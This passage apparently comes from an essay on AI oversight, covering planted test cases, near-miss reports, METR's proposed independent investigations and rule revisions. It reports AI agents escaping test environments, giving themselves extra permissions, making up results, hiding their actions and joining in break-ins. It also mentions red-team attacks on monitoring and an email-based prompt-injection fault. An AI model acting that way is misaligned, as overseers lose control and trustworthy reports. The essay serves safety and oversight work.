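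Suppose two reviewers each have their line at 1 in the worked case, either can stop a system, and their errors are independent. Together they would stop 97% of the dangerous systems and 29% of the safe ones. A single reviewer who tightens the line to 0.5 would stop 93% of the dangerous systems and 31% of the safe ones. The two reviewers do better on both counts because the second review adds information, which tightening one reviewer's line does not.

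Real reviewers would gain less, because they read the same test results and an omission in the file misleads them both. They also have to work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for rare objects did not find more when two of them searched together.

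Blinding takes time, and it can remove evidence that the reviewer needs. If the last incident revealed a weakness that the new model may share, the reviewer should know about it. Someone else can put the cause of the incident in the file and leave out the damage and the publicity. The reviewer gives a verdict, then sees everything, and may change the verdict with a written explanation. Reviewers can't be kept completely unaware of a break-in that made world news, so blinding works better for hiding earlier verdicts than famous accidents.

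### Planted cases and the search for rare dangers

Airports have used planted cases for years because their screeners almost never see a real bomb. People who search for rare things miss many of them. In an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Breast cancer is also rare among the people radiologists screen, with three or four cases per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

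Most of this seems to be a change in the criterion. When targets are rare, people say "nothing there" more readily, so they make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. *XRIndex*, a paper on choosing security screeners, states that rarity affects the criterion and does not appear to affect sensitivity. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image. A release committee that had not seen a dangerous model for years might also read less of each file, and lowering its threshold would not help it notice problems in the parts it had not read.

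These findings seem to conflict with the blue-dot experiments, in which people without feedback widened their category as its members became rare. Screeners rarely learn what they missed, so one might expect them to become stricter too. The difference may be that the dots are in plain view, while screeners have to find a gun in a suitcase. If so, AI evaluators who search long records for misconduct should worry more about missing it, and committees that rule on conduct already described to them should worry more about widening their definitions.

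Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise lack. When a screener spots a fictional weapon, the machine immediately reveals that it was not real. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a standard must take further training.

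Planted cases are hard to fault as a way of measuring performance, but the evidence that they improve it is more mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect* reports a benefit from scattering them among ordinary searches. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped. The burst also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it moved the criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each scan. An AI company that can afford planted cases or a second reviewer, but not both, might do better to hire the reviewer.

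AI companies can plant test cases among the records that their monitors and on-call staff check. There are enough of these records to measure both missed dangers and false alarms. Outsiders already do something similar. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and another worked with a Redwood Research employee for three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses. They tested whether monitors miss dangerous conduct, and a company would also need harmless records to measure false alarms.

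Planting cases for a release committee is much harder. The members know which models their company is about to release, and a convincing false file could take weeks to write. A committee might see two planted cases a year, too few to estimate the committee's sensitivity. Planted cases could also teach people to recognise only the last disaster, if their writers keep copying the July break-in. Staff who expect planted alerts may dismiss a real one as another exercise. To prevent this, they should have to act on every alert until the system marks it as planted.

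### Near-miss reports and written reasons

People can use planted cases to measure how well they spot danger, and near-miss reports to learn how often real danger occurs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect detailed reports of accidents and near misses. Investigators can study one case closely or look for patterns across many. A register that covers only actual harm would miss faults that security researchers find before they cause harm, such as one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a malicious email make the agent reveal private information.

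METR has begun to collect such cases for AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR published 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to much non-public information.

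This list should affect how much the Hugging Face incident changed people's minds two months later. People who had read it already knew that agents sometimes escape and hide what they have done, so for them the main news in July was how many agents could act together and how much damage they could do. Someone who had never heard of such behaviour had much more to learn, and a large change of mind would have been rational. Regular reports make the next incident less surprising, which should make the reaction to it steadier.

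But the count of 44 comes without the number of trials, and companies that search harder will find more. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Andy Kim worried at a September hearing that many agent incidents may never become public. A useful reporting system would collect the number and type of runs along with the incidents, and record both what each near miss led to and what it could have led to.

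Reports can also be used against the people who write them. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in, though OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, suggested that AI companies should pay for any damage their systems cause. Liability would encourage companies to prevent accidents, but also to write less down. Legislators could bar lawyers from using near-miss reports in court, but that would make it harder for victims to prove their case.

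Written reasons let people review decisions later, as near-miss reports let them review events. A committee that records its estimate of the danger, the evidence behind it and what would change its mind can later check its memory against that record, which guards against hindsight bias. If a rule had required OpenAI's responders to write down why they let a test continue on June 27, others could at least have examined their reason.

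Barkett and colleagues want companies to go further. Staff who object to a release on safety grounds should get a written reply, and the objection should go to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship. Before each release, staff should also imagine that it has failed and describe the decisions that could plausibly have caused the failure. That exercise makes people state risks they had silently accepted.

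A review date matters most for exceptions. If a company lets one test run without monitoring, the permission should end on a set day unless somebody argues for it again. NASA's waivers for damaged seals show the danger of letting an exception become routine. The main drawback is the staff time reviews take, and a review can also become a formality. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough. No experiment has tested whether written reasons make release committees more consistent.

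### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such incidents. Companies would log them all and examine the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also try to learn whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. This directly addresses the problem of luck, because it treats what happened as one of several possible outcomes.

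The investigators would then look for the cause. For example, particular training runs might have rewarded the behaviour, or it might have appeared suddenly. They would also judge whether the company's planned repairs addressed the cause, which would help separate a useful change from one that merely looks strict.

This needs far more access than companies have usually given. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether it still misbehaved. METR's later inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this, as it covered a narrow range of dates and had limits on publication. Still, Redwood Research called OpenAI's release of about 1,300 agent records to the investigators an excellent precedent.

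METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Because companies may release another model before it ends, METR suggests publishing the basic facts earlier, from a narrower inquiry. Publishing early would help a committee decide what to restrict, but it could also entrench a mistaken explanation. Anthropic's first account of its own break-ins was more generous to its models than its September account.

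Full access does not guarantee an answer either. Anthropic had full access to its own training and still found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether it was in a simulation. Its checks before release had not revealed how badly misaligned the model was. An outside team might do better because it has less reason to accept a comfortable explanation, but it would know the systems less well.

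If companies investigate the "most serious" incidents, and take that to mean the most damaging, they will study accidents and neglect near misses with the same cause. This would repeat the outcome bias that the investigations should correct. Companies would do better to select incidents by the harm that could have followed, and to add a few of the others at random to check their ratings.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for bringing outsiders in before anything goes wrong. According to Apollo, outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, and the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing that version could not have caught it. Evaluators working inside a company with an employee's access could have examined the monitoring and how staff handled alerts. Apollo has been moving into this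 kind of work and would benefit if companies adopted it. Still, its point about timing holds at least for the model mainly responsible for the break-in, which was still in internal testing.

People who spend months inside a company may come to share its view of which problems are minor, as the aviation regulator did with Boeing. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that such arrangements raise questions about independence and transparency. Barkett and colleagues prefer the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. It is independent of the aviation regulator and the industry, and it publishes its findings in full. An AI equivalent would need legal authority, since companies currently decide whom to admit and what the visitors may publish.

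### When the rule itself is wrong

The main objection to keeping a rule fixed is that the rule may be a bad one. A company may set its threshold using a test on which every new model gets a perfect score, or discover a danger that the threshold does not cover. Keeping the old rule would then be a mistake, and could do more harm the longer the company kept it. Fixing a rule in advance may also seem to achieve little, because the people who own it can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

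A fixed rule cannot stop a company from loosening its standard, but it can make the loosening visible. When a company changes a published threshold, others can compare the two versions and ask for the reason. Nobody outside can tell when a committee gradually starts judging its files more leniently, and the members may not notice either.

Outsiders then need to distinguish a justified revision from a convenient one. Whether a revision loosens the rule is weak evidence on its own, and its timing can be stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose 40% of revisions are convenient, and that 90% of convenient revisions loosen the rule, compared with 50% of justified ones. If a revision loosened the rule, the chance that it was convenient rises from 40% to only 55%. Now suppose the revision also cleared a model that was waiting for approval, which is true of 80% of convenient loosenings and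 20% of justified ones. The chance then rises to 83%.

The timing of a rule change can still mislead, because a company often discovers what is wrong with a threshold when a model first reaches it. The company could remove much of the doubt by applying the new rule only from the next model on, but this would delay a model that may be safe.

A justified revision should also rest on evidence the company would have accepted whichever way it pointed. Ideally, the company said in advance what would make it change the rule. If it drops a test because the results are noisy, it should also drop equally noisy tests that favour release. It can also apply the old and new rules to the same past cases, including some that ended badly. A new rule that would have let the July tests continue needs a very good defence, however sensible it sounds in the abstract. Outsiders can judge a revision this way without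 guessing the company's motives. A change that suits the company may still be correct, and the comparison would help to show it.

Companies could also make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen one. Staff could restrict a system as soon as they suspect a new danger, but relaxing a restriction would require fresh evidence and the agreement of someone with no stake in the release. This suits cases where missing a danger would do far more harm than a delay. Over the years, though, companies would add a restriction after every incident and seldom remove one, and a restriction on testing can stop people from collecting the results that would show it was unnecessary. Each emergency restriction therefore needs a date on which an independent reviewer decides whether the evidence still supports it.
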